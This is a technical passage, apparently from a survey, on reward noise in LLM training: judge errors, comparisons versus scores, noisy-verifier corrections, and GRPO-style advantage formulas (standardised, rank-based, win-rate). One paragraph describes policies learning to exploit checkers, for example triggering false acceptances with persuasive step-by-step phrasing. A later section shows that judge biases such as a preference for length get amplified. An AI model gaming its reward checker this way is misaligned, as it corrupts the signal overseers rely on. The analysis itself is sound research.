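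Suppose one response is truly one unit better than another and s = 1. The scores are in the wrong order when the individual errors favour the worse response by more than one unit. If the errors are normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a wrong order is Φ(−1/√2), or about 24%. For responses half a unit apart, it is 36%. These probabilities are the same whether t is 0 or 100. If the true qualities in a group of eight also have a standard deviation of 1, then on average 7 of the 28 pairs will be in the wrong order.

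Having a judge compare the responses directly can lower the error rate. If its estimate of the difference has standard deviation σ, it picks the worse response with probability Φ(−1/σ). This is lower than the error rate from sorting scores when σ² is below 2s². With σ = 1, the error rate falls from 24% to 16%.

More judgements also help. Averaging four independent scores for each response reduces the 24% to 8%. For pairwise verdicts, Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needs 11 repeats on average, and 15 for the least stable questions, to match the majority of all 50 trials with 95% probability.

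However, repeats only average out the part of the error that changes from one run to the next. Repeating the same prompt measures the randomness in the judge's sampling but misses any error that comes from how the instruction is phrased. Yagubyan also tried a second set of instructions with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about repeats for a judge that marks responses against a checklist. In a pilot with 20 responses, the scores were identical on both runs, but in the main experiment the judge still got 4.7% of the checklist items wrong.

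Repeated judgments can't reduce the misordering rate below a minimum set by the judge's persistent errors. In the example with s = 1, if half of s² comes from errors that the judge repeats every time, that minimum is 16%. Varying the instructions or using several different judges can lower it, as long as the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

### Why one bit can be enough

Shah and colleagues proved that learning from comparisons doesn't require far more samples than learning from scores, at least as the amount of data grows, even though each comparison supplies at most one bit.

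Their theorem concerns d items and n judgements. In one design, people score each item n/d times with noise of standard deviation σ_c. In the other, they compare every pair equally often, and each comparison depends on the true difference plus noise of standard deviation σ_o. The theorem bounds the *minimax risk*, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimator in its worst case. Per item, the risk is

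scores: dσ_c² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and B is the largest quality, positive or negative, that an item can have when the average is zero.

The error of both formats is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of judgements halves it. Which format is better depends on the noise levels and B, but not on how many items or judgements there are. Comparisons can recover distances because noise makes their outcomes vary. An item that wins 98% of its comparisons with another is about twice as far ahead of it as one that wins 84%. If judges never made mistakes, comparisons would show only the order. The upper bound grows so large when B is much greater than σ_o because estimating a distance then requires estimating probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

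The theorem establishes how the error shrinks, but it only loosely determines when one format becomes better than the other. The largest possible value of κ is 1/4, which makes the two constants 0.0002 and 80. Even then, the bounds guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and for scores only when σ_o is more than about 70 times σ_c. Nearly every realistic case falls between these limits.

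Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues restated the result as a decision rule in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Comparisons are better when b_u × σ_o² < σ_c², and scores are better when b_ℓ × σ_o² > σ_c², where b_u and b_ℓ depend on σ_o and B but not on n or d. The rule doesn't cover cases between the two conditions, and the researchers left the exact boundary to future work. Their simulations suggest that the upper bound on the error is very pessimistic. With B and σ_o both equal to 1, the constant in the error was at most about 9, while the 2014 upper bound gives about 10,000.

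For closely matched items, a standard large-sample calculation shows how noisy comparisons can be and still give a lower error than scores. A verdict on two nearly equal items contains 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical reading of their difference with the same noise. With many items and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the average squared error from comparisons is therefore about (π/4) × dσ_o²/n, which is lower than the error from scores if σ_o is below about 1.13σ_c.

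Sorting two scores is equivalent to a comparison with σ_o = 1.41σ_c. So if σ_o is between 1.13σ_c and 1.41σ_c, a direct comparison is right more often than the order of two scores, but the numerical scores still give better estimates overall. In most of the Mechanical Turk tasks, people compared more accurately than their sorted scores would suggest, but this isn't quite enough to prove that collecting comparisons is better.

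The theorem also assumes that every score has independent noise. Shared errors would make raw scores worse than the formula suggests.

Shah and colleagues tested the full procedure on three of the Mechanical Turk tasks. They repeatedly drew five people from each version of a task, estimated the true values from their answers, and rescaled everything to run from −1 to 1. The last two columns show how well the estimated order matched the true one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

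| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Order, comparisons | Order, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did on all three tasks, but they were no better at recovering the values for spelling mistakes. This fits the theory, since spelling was also the task where comparing had the least clear advantage in accuracy over scoring.

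The city-distance results should be read with caution because the two papers disagree. The 2014 paper gave an error rate of 46% for sorted distance estimates, but the 2015 paper gives 20%, which would leave comparisons (17%) only slightly ahead. Yet both papers report the same 0.085 for how well five people's distance estimates recovered the true order, which is hard to reconcile with an individual error rate of only 20%. The 2015 paper also puts scoring slightly ahead of comparison for taglines, with error rates of 42% and 44%. The case for comparison is safer if it rests on the other tasks, such as circle areas and piano notes. The researchers' advice, which doesn't depend on any of these figures, is to collect a few judgements of each kind where the truth is known, measure the noise, and then choose.

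The error also depends on which pairs are compared. The 2015 paper shows that comparing all pairs evenly or comparing every item with one central item gives the best possible rate, but comparing items in a chain does not. For eight responses and a fixed total number of comparisons, the corresponding formula for measured differences gives an error 1.75 times as large for the central design as for comparing all pairs, and 3 times as large for the chain.

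### Noise in the reward and variance in the update

So far, "noise" has meant the difference between a reward and the response's true quality. Baselines address a different problem, the variance caused by which responses the policy happens to sample.

Suppose a policy can give only a right or a wrong answer and has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of the right answer. If it is right with probability p, the gradient term ∇ log π is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. Let p = 0.5, and let the rewards be 101 for right and 100 for wrong. Without a baseline, a sampled right answer gives an update of 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 and a wrong one gives 100 × (−0.5) = −50. These updates have the correct average, 0.25, but each is about 50 away from it. If we subtract the average reward of 100.5, the right answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the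 average is unchanged and the variance is zero.

Subtracting the average reward can increase the variance. Suppose the probability of a right answer is p = 0.8, and rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, the updates for right and wrong answers are 0.2 and 0, with a variance of 0.0064. With a baseline of 0.8, they are 0.04 and 0.64, with a variance of 0.0576, nine times as large. The average update is 0.16 in both cases. The variance rises because the rare wrong answer has the larger gradient term and the baseline also gives it the larger weight. A baseline of 0.2 would minimize the variance.

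In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) rule this out by assuming that the squared size of the gradient term is uncorrelated with the reward. They prove that, as groups grow, the group mean does at least as well as any baseline that depends only on the prompt, and better than no baseline. The assumption probably holds only roughly for a language model, since unusual responses tend to have larger gradients. But a mean baseline will still be much better than none when the rewards contain a large arbitrary constant.

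Zhou and colleagues also rewrite the update for one prompt as an average over all pairs of responses in the group. A pair y_i and y_j with rewards r_i and r_j contributes

½ × (∇ log π(y_i) − ∇ log π(y_j)) × (r_i − r_j)

This is for the version that subtracts the mean of the other responses, which differs from subtracting the full mean only by a constant factor. The shared error c drops out because only differences between rewards appear. Subtracting the group mean removes both a constant that belongs to the prompt and an error that changes each time the judge sees a new group. A value model can learn only the constant.

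Errors specific to individual responses stay in the update. Neither a baseline nor a larger group corrects consistent errors, so an update can have low variance and still point in the wrong direction.

Group size has its own effect on the variance. Gong and colleagues give an exact formula for the expected squared error of the gradient with B prompts and G responses to each:

V₁/B + V₂/(BG) + V₃/(BG(G − 1))

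V₁ measures how much the ideal gradient differs between prompts. V₂ is the variation that would remain within a prompt if the policy's true average reward were known, and V₃ is the variation added by estimating that average from the group. Zhou and colleagues had already shown that V₃ shrinks faster than the rest as groups grow, and they consider it negligible in groups of 64 responses.

But if the total number of responses BG is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and the best group size is 1 + √(V₃/V₁). For example, if V₃ is 49 times V₁, the best size is 8. Leaving out the V₂ term, which doesn't change under a fixed budget, the error is 15 units with groups of 8, 51 with groups of 2 and about 65 with groups of 64. Random judging errors raise V₃ but not V₁, so the best group size is larger when rewards are noisier. The best size also changed during training in Gong and colleagues' experiments,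 and re-estimating it along the way produced better models than any fixed size they tried.

### Right-or-wrong rewards with random mistakes

A checker that says only "right" or "wrong" makes errors of a special kind, because it can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analysed what happens when such flips are random. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. The average observed reward is then

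ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right answers earn 0.8. Subtracting the mean removes the constant 0.1 but leaves a gap of 0.7 where there should be a gap of 1. The expected update therefore points in the right direction at 70% of its proper strength. If the two error rates add up to 1, there is no signal left, and above that the policy learns to prefer wrong answers. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the 70% somewhat but doesn't restore the full strength.)

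Since the distortion is a straight line, it is easy to undo if the error rates are known:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

On average, the corrected reward equals the true reward. El Mansouri and colleagues mostly tested the correction with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In standard GRPO that division cancels the correction, so they divided instead by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without the flips.

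They first flipped correct rewards on purpose while training small models on grade-school maths problems. The table shows final accuracy with Dr. GRPO.

| Model | ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | No flips | Flips, uncorrected | Flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

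The correction was then tested with real reward models, whose error rates were estimated from problems with known answers. One reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. When Llama was trained with this reward model, the correction raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the correction raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

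In these experiments, the correction rescales the advantages but removes no noise from them. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, and the ρ⁺ in the formula cancels when the group mean is subtracted. This leaves the ordinary noisy advantage divided by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, a divisor that is the same for every response. The rescaling gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, so weakening that penalty might produce much the same gains. Recovering the clean signal also cannot explain why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained without flips (71.0% against 65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but ordinary variation between training runs could also be responsible.

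The same penalty may explain a disagreement about whether random flips do lasting harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that flips mainly slow learning as long as ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ is below 1. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that flips also lower the accuracy at which training settles. Their proof holds the penalty fixed, so a weaker reward signal reaches a balance with it sooner. The distinction may matter little in practice, because training budgets are limited and a slower run ends at a lower accuracy anyway.

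Corrections also increase variance. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the formula turns an observed 1 into 6 and an observed 0 into −4. A right answer then receives 6 or −4 with equal probability, which averages to the correct value of 1 but has a standard deviation of 5. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a correction of this type and a second one that aims only to get the direction of the expected update right. The second needs only the rate of wrongly rejected answers. Both improved training, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

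All of these results assume that a flip is equally likely for every wrong answer, but real checkers make more predictable errors. El Mansouri and colleagues mention judge models that accept wrong solutions because of a persuasive phrase about solving the problem step by step, and the policy can learn to trigger such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, finds that random errors mostly delay learning, while wrongly accepted answers that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. As the policy produces more of these answers, the false-positive rate rises, so a correction based on the rate measured at the start of training becomes inaccurate.

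## Centred scores, standardised scores, ranks and win rates

After a judge scores a group of responses, the training algorithm turns the scores into advantages. Several formulas do this, and they differ in how much information from the original scores they keep.

### The formulas

*Centring* subtracts the group mean from each reward and so keeps the differences between rewards:

centred score = r_i − mean

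The *leave-one-out* baseline subtracts the mean of the other G − 1 rewards instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the result is a multiple of the centred score:

r_i − mean of the others = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − mean)

GRPO's *standardised score* also divides by the group's standard deviation, which keeps only the ratios between the differences:

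standardised score = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean square of the standardised scores is 1 in every group. No score in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses and 2.65 for eight. With two responses the scores are always +1 and −1, so standardising is the same as ranking.

The *rank-based advantage* in GOPO keeps only the order and spaces the responses evenly from 2 to −2, with rank 1 for the best:

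rank-based advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The *win rate* is the share of its siblings that a response beats:

win rate = siblings beaten / (G − 1)

The wins can come from a judge that compares responses directly or from sorting responses by their separate scores. If the comparisons are consistent and include no ties, the response in rank k beats G − k other responses, and its rank-based advantage is 4 × (win rate) − 2. Win rates can therefore contain more information than ranks only when some comparisons are tied, contradictory or repeated.

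The table applies the formulas to two groups of four.

| Signal | Scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 | Scores 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | −1.3, −1.2, −1.1, 3.6 | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.73, −1.60, −1.47, 4.80 | −0.0020, −0.0007, 0.0007, 0.0020 |
| Standardised | −0.63, −0.58, −0.53, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Rank-based | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
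| Win rate | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |

Ranks have a longer history in *evolution strategies*, which improve a solution by trying random variations of it and moving toward those with the highest score, or *fitness*. The early versions of the 1960s and 1970s already used only the order of the fitness values, since they kept the best few variations and dropped the rest. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, estimated a gradient from the variations, much as policy-gradient methods do. They replaced each fitness value with a fixed number that depended only on its rank, a step they called *fitness shaping*. These numbers don't have to be evenly spaced, and theirs rose steeply among the best variations and were identical for the worse half. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used evenly spaced ranks when they trained neural networks to play Atari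 games with an evolution strategy, to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to get stuck early.

### Outliers and stretched scales

The last score in the table's first group is an outlier. With centring alone, its advantage grows without limit as the score rises. If the score were 50 instead of 5, its advantage would be 37.35 instead of 3.6. Standardising already prevents this, because the outlier's advantage stays at about 1.73 however high its score goes.

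Under standardisation, the outlier leaves the other three responses with similar advantages, all between −0.63 and −0.53. The policy therefore learns to avoid them about equally, even though one scored three times as high as another. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that an extreme score often pushes the other advantages toward zero. This is roughly right for large groups. In a group of G responses, the other advantages approach −1/√(G − 1), which is −0.13 when G is 64, but −0.38 when G is eight and −0.58 when G is four.

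Ranking separates the three responses again, and the third one changes sign, from −0.53 to 0.67. This is an improvement if the reward model gave the 5.0 by mistake, because the third response may well be the best in an otherwise ordinary group and worth reinforcing. But if the 5.0 went to the only response that solved the problem, ranking reinforces a failed attempt a third as strongly as the success.

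In both cases the outlier gets the highest advantage. Ranks keep the size of its score from affecting the other responses' advantages, but the policy can still learn to imitate the outlier.

Ranks also stay the same when the score scale is stretched unevenly. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 standardise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a second reward model puts the responses in the same order but outputs the exponentials of these scores (2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6), the standardised scores are −0.91, −0.68, −0.05 and 1.64. The third response is clearly reinforced under the first model but slightly discouraged under the second, while its rank-based advantage is 0.67 under both.

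Niu and colleagues give a reason to expect stretched scores. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with score gap δ is −log sigmoid(δ), and its slope, sigmoid(δ) − 1, is negative for every δ, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. This holds only if all the labels for the pair agree. If 73% of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, and training narrows any wider gap. Many datasets label each pair only once, so training will still push a reward model that memorises its pairs to widen the gaps.

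They also point out that rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. This limit is useful if the algorithm only centres the rewards. It makes no difference if the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, because the advantages then have a mean square of 1 whatever the rewards were.

### Gaps that may be noise

The second group in the table has the opposite problem. If the judge's score for the same response varies by about 0.01 between runs, the order of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 is close to random. Centring gives these responses tiny advantages, so the policy hardly changes. Standardising gives the best one an advantage of 1.34, which is more than a right answer gets in a group with two right and two wrong answers.

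Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an *illusory advantage*. They train image generators, and reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar-looking images generated from the same prompt. In their experiments, one reward model's scores kept rising while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style, and another reward model led to oversaturated colours. They blame the small standard deviation, and derive that the gradient's size is proportional to 1 / (standard deviation).

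That derivation holds the centred scores fixed, but in a tightly clustered group they shrink together with the standard deviation. A tight group therefore gets an update about as large as any other group's, but that update may be almost entirely noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the random error in a prompt's update under this scaling, and the bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. For a given amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the bound.

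Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates from a model that compares two images at a time, and then standardises the win rates. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates solve the problem because they spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. For eight fully ordered images, the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33, much larger than that of clustered scores. But standardising divides by this standard deviation, so every fully ordered group of eight gets the same eight advantages, however close the images were. In the second worked group, the standardised win rates are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as the standardised scores. GOPO's advantages for that group are 1.49 times as large.

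So ranking cannot remove the illusory advantage and can only change how a group's total push is divided among the responses. With scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.510, standardising the scores gives the last response an advantage of 1.70, while standardising the win rates gives it 1.34. Any benefit from Pref-GRPO must come from this change in spacing or from a more accurate judge.

A judge that compares responses directly could in principle report that they are equally good, but Pref-GRPO's formula gives every pair one winner. Eight images make 28 pairs, so the average image wins 3.5 comparisons. No image can win exactly 3.5, so the win rates can never all be equal. Even eight identical images would get advantages with a mean square of 1.

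If the judge gave several verdicts per pair, or could declare a tie worth half a win, near-equal responses would have win rates close to 0.5. Centring these win rates without dividing by their standard deviation would keep the advantages small. A response that beats the others in its group 55% of the time would get 0.05, and one that beats them 95% of the time would get 0.45.

### Rewards that depend on the siblings

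The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged requires the baseline not to depend on the response. The leave-one-out mean of ordinary scores meets this condition, but the leave-one-out mean of win rates does not, because each time a response beats a sibling, it lowers that sibling's win rate.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what centring does to such rewards. They proved that GRPO, without the division, trains the policy to raise

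own expected reward − 1/(G − 1) × effect on the siblings' total reward

The second term does no harm for win rates. The win rates in a group always add up to G/2, so when one response gains a win, another loses one, and both terms push in the same direction. The policy learns to write responses that beat its own typical responses, which is presumably what the designer wanted. But the average win rate within a group stays at one half throughout training, so it can't measure progress.

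The second term does more harm when the reward is meant to make the group diverse. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the mean cancels it. In a group of eight, three-sevenths of the bonus's intended weight remains. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two samples per question. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

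### Ties and right-or-wrong rewards

GOPO's formula assumes that every response has its own rank, and Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties. This rarely matters with a reward model, because its scores have many decimal places and so seldom tie. But nearly every group has ties when rewards are right-or-wrong.

In the earlier group 1, 0, 0, 1, a plain sort has to put one right answer above the other, so the right answers get 2 and 0.67, and the wrong answers get −0.67 and −2. The gap between the two right answers depends only on how the sorting routine orders equal values. This is a bigger problem when every answer in a group has the same reward. GRPO gives eight right answers an advantage of zero each, but a plain sort spreads their advantages from −2 to 2.

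Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often they would occur from the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 maths problems. If the model is right with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Averaged over the problems, this chance is 44% for groups of eight and still 17% for groups of 64.

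The standard remedy in statistics is to give tied items their average rank. If k of the G answers are right, the rank-based advantages become

right answers: 2(G − k)/(G − 1)

wrong answers: −2k/(G − 1)

These are exactly twice the leave-one-out advantages. In the group of four they are +1.33 and −1.33, and in a unanimous group they are zero. So when ties are averaged, ranking right-or-wrong rewards is the same as centring them and taking a larger step.

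Ranking adds something only if other information breaks the ties. Niu and colleagues use a model that they trained to order several responses at once. Right answers always rank above wrong ones, and among right answers those in a shorter length band come first. One version of their reward adds a small bonus to the checker's verdict:

reward = verdict + 0.1 × tanh(G/rank − 1)

The bonus is at most 0.1, so it cannot outweigh correctness in a group with both right and wrong answers. But if all eight answers are right, only the bonus varies, and standardising would scale that variation up to a standard deviation of 1. The lowest-ranked answer would get an advantage of −1.58 despite being right. Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages so that a right answer never gets less than −0.001 and a wrong answer never gets more than 0.001.

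They also tested how much the learned order matters by randomly shuffling the right answers among themselves and the wrong answers among themselves. Average accuracy on four sets of maths problems was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the learned order. So 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain didn't depend on knowing which right answers, or which wrong ones, were better.

The clipping may explain this surprising result. If the random version also used it, a group in which every answer was right kept its positive advantages and lost nearly all of its negative ones. The policy would then have been reinforced for right answers even when there were no wrong ones to compare them with, which is in effect an absolute reward.

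### The size of the update

The random part of GOPO's updates has about 1.7 times the expected squared size of GRPO's because of how GOPO spaces its ranks. The whole numbers from 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12. GOPO's advantages are spaced 4/(G − 1) apart instead of 1 apart, so their variance is

16/(G − 1)² × (G² − 1)/12 = 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

Their mean is zero, so their variance equals their mean square. At G = 8 it is 36/21, or 1.71, compared with 1 for standardised scores. It is 2.22 at G = 4 and falls toward 1.33 in very large groups. The typical advantage at G = 8 is therefore √1.71, or 1.31, times as large as with standardised scores.

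With plain gradient steps at the same learning rate, advantages that are 1.31 times as large move the weights about 1.31 times as far. The policy's divergence from its previous version grows with the square of the step's size, so the divergence is about 1.71 times as large. Choi and colleagues use this argument to explain why GOPO's policy moves away from the starting model faster than GRPO's.

Language-model training usually uses Adam, though, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 therefore hardly changes the size of the step. But, as with El Mansouri and colleagues' correction, it increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, equivalent to cutting the penalty to 76% of its strength.

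The easiest way to make the comparison fair is to divide the rank-based advantages by 1.31, so that they run from −1.53 to 1.53. Standardising the ranks does this automatically at any group size. Researchers could also tune the learning rate and the penalty separately for each method, or compare the two policies when they have drifted equally far from the starting model. Choi and colleagues state a single learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and mostly compare GOPO with GRPO after the same number of steps. Some of GOPO's faster improvement may therefore come from its larger advantages rather than from ranking.

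They argue that ranking is more stable in large groups, because their upper bound on the size of GRPO's gradient grows with the group size G, while their bound for GOPO doesn't. But GRPO also has a tighter bound that doesn't grow with G. Standardised scores have a mean square of 1, so their average absolute size can't exceed 1. GRPO's gradient is the average of the individual gradients weighted by these scores, so it can't be longer than the longest individual gradient. For GOPO with eight responses, the same reasoning gives a limit 1.14 times as high.

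### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues object to two divisions in GRPO. Dividing each response's contribution by its length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. They argue that dividing by the standard deviation creates a *difficulty bias*, because questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy have a small standard deviation and so get extra weight. Their Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops both divisions.

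Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for what the second division does to right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. A right answer then has a standardised score of (G − k)/(Gσ) and a wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Adding up the gradient terms with these weights gives

GRPO: σ × (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

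Dr. GRPO: σ² × (the same difference)

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantages in GRPO (right, wrong) | Weight of the prompt, GRPO | Weight of the prompt, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

So even in GRPO, an evenly split group gets the largest weight. A group with one right answer gets 66% as much weight as an even split in GRPO, and 44% as much in Dr. GRPO. The bias exists only relative to Dr. GRPO's objective, the average success rate.

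In very large groups, GRPO instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. Raising a success rate from 5% to 6%, or from 94% to 95%, therefore counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The extra weight is harder to justify when the success rate is already high.

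The extra weight on hard prompts may be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable weight, using groups of eight responses. The success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts rose to 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But σ is never above 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. Part of the gap may be due to this larger step size, as in the comparison between GOPO and GRPO. The reweighting is also milder in small groups, where hard prompts often produce no right answer. In the simulation, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient with GRPO and 14.3% with Dr. GRPO.

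*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a distortion in both centred and standardised scores. Suppose the policy gets a prompt right 95% of the time, so the true advantage of a right answer is 0.05. If training uses only groups of eight with at least one wrong answer, the group mean is at most 0.875, and the centred score of a right answer is at least 0.125, more than double its true advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation only rescales this error. The overestimate disappears on average if groups whose answers are all right or all wrong stay in the batch and count as zeros, but not if training replaces them with new groups.

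Experiments haven't settled the matter. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO, which kept wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy, but they removed both divisions together, and the length division is the more likely cause. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the changes separately on grade-school maths with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, so the average gain was smaller than the difference between the two runs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model expressed its uncertainty more accurately without the division, scoring 0.06 higher on average.

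The objection to standard-deviation scaling also applies to ranks. A full ranking of eight responses always has the same spread, so a prompt with eight nearly identical summaries gets as much weight as one where the summaries range from excellent to useless. Of these transformations, only centring gives the second prompt more weight, and it requires the reward model's scale to mean roughly the same thing on both prompts.

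## How ranking within a group makes a behaviour more common

Training turns advantages into changes in what the policy writes. An idealised update makes the effect easy to follow. Each step multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that depends on its advantage A, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × A(y))

The step size η controls how far the policy moves. With η = 0.1, an advantage of +1 multiplies a response's probability by 1.105 before rescaling. Real training adjusts weights that all responses share, so it follows this formula only roughly.

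### Steady growth in the log-odds

Suppose a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt shows some behaviour, such as checking the answer before giving it. A response with the behaviour beats one without it with probability w, and nothing else affects the judge's verdicts except chance, so a comparison between two responses of the same kind is a coin toss. Each sibling shows the behaviour with probability p, which gives these expected win rates:

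with the behaviour: p × ½ + (1 − p) × w

without it: p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × ½

The difference between the two win rates is w − ½, which does not depend on p. As the behaviour spreads, responses that have it win less often because they are compared more often with other responses that have it, but the win rate of responses without it falls equally fast. The rank-based advantage of Choi and colleagues equals 4 × (win rate) − 2, so the expected advantages of the two kinds of response differ by 4w − 2 for any p.

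The rescaling cancels out of the odds p/(1 − p). Each step therefore multiplies the odds by exp(η(4w − 2)), and the log-odds rise by the constant amount η(4w − 2). Going from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds from −2.20 to +2.20. With η = 0.1, this takes the following number of steps:

| Win probability w | Rise in log-odds per step | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 37 |
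| 0.6 | 0.04 | 110 |
| 0.51 | 0.004 | about 1,100 |

This derivation holds whether or not the behaviour is useful. If longer responses win 60% of comparisons without being any better, their share also rises from 10% to 90% in 110 steps. A bias of this size may hardly lower a judge's measured accuracy, but its effect compounds during training.

In practice, w changes as the policy changes. Imagine a judge that always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and otherwise prefers the longer response. If length is unrelated to correctness and half of all answers are correct, a long response beats a short one 75% of the time. Once 90% of answers are correct, correctness decides fewer comparisons, and the long response wins 91% of the time. The advantages from a full ranking always have the same spread, so as the policy improves, they depend more on whatever still varies between responses, such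 as length.

### Success amplification under GRPO

When the behaviour is giving the right answer and the checker makes no errors, w is 1 and the rank-based advantages of right and wrong answers always differ by 2 on average. With GRPO's standardised scores and very large groups, the difference is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the same factor that gives very easy and very hard prompts extra weight. This is 2 at p = 0.5, the same as with ranks, but 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01. With the same step size, raising p from 10% to 90% takes about 19 steps with GRPO and 22 with ranks, while raising it from 1% to 10% takes about 4 steps with GRPO and 12 with ranks.

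Small groups remove most of that head start, because they limit how large an advantage can be and because most groups of eight contain no right answer when p = 0.01. Averaged over all groups, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is then 2.6 instead of 10, and the share of right answers takes about 10 steps to rise from 1% to 10%.

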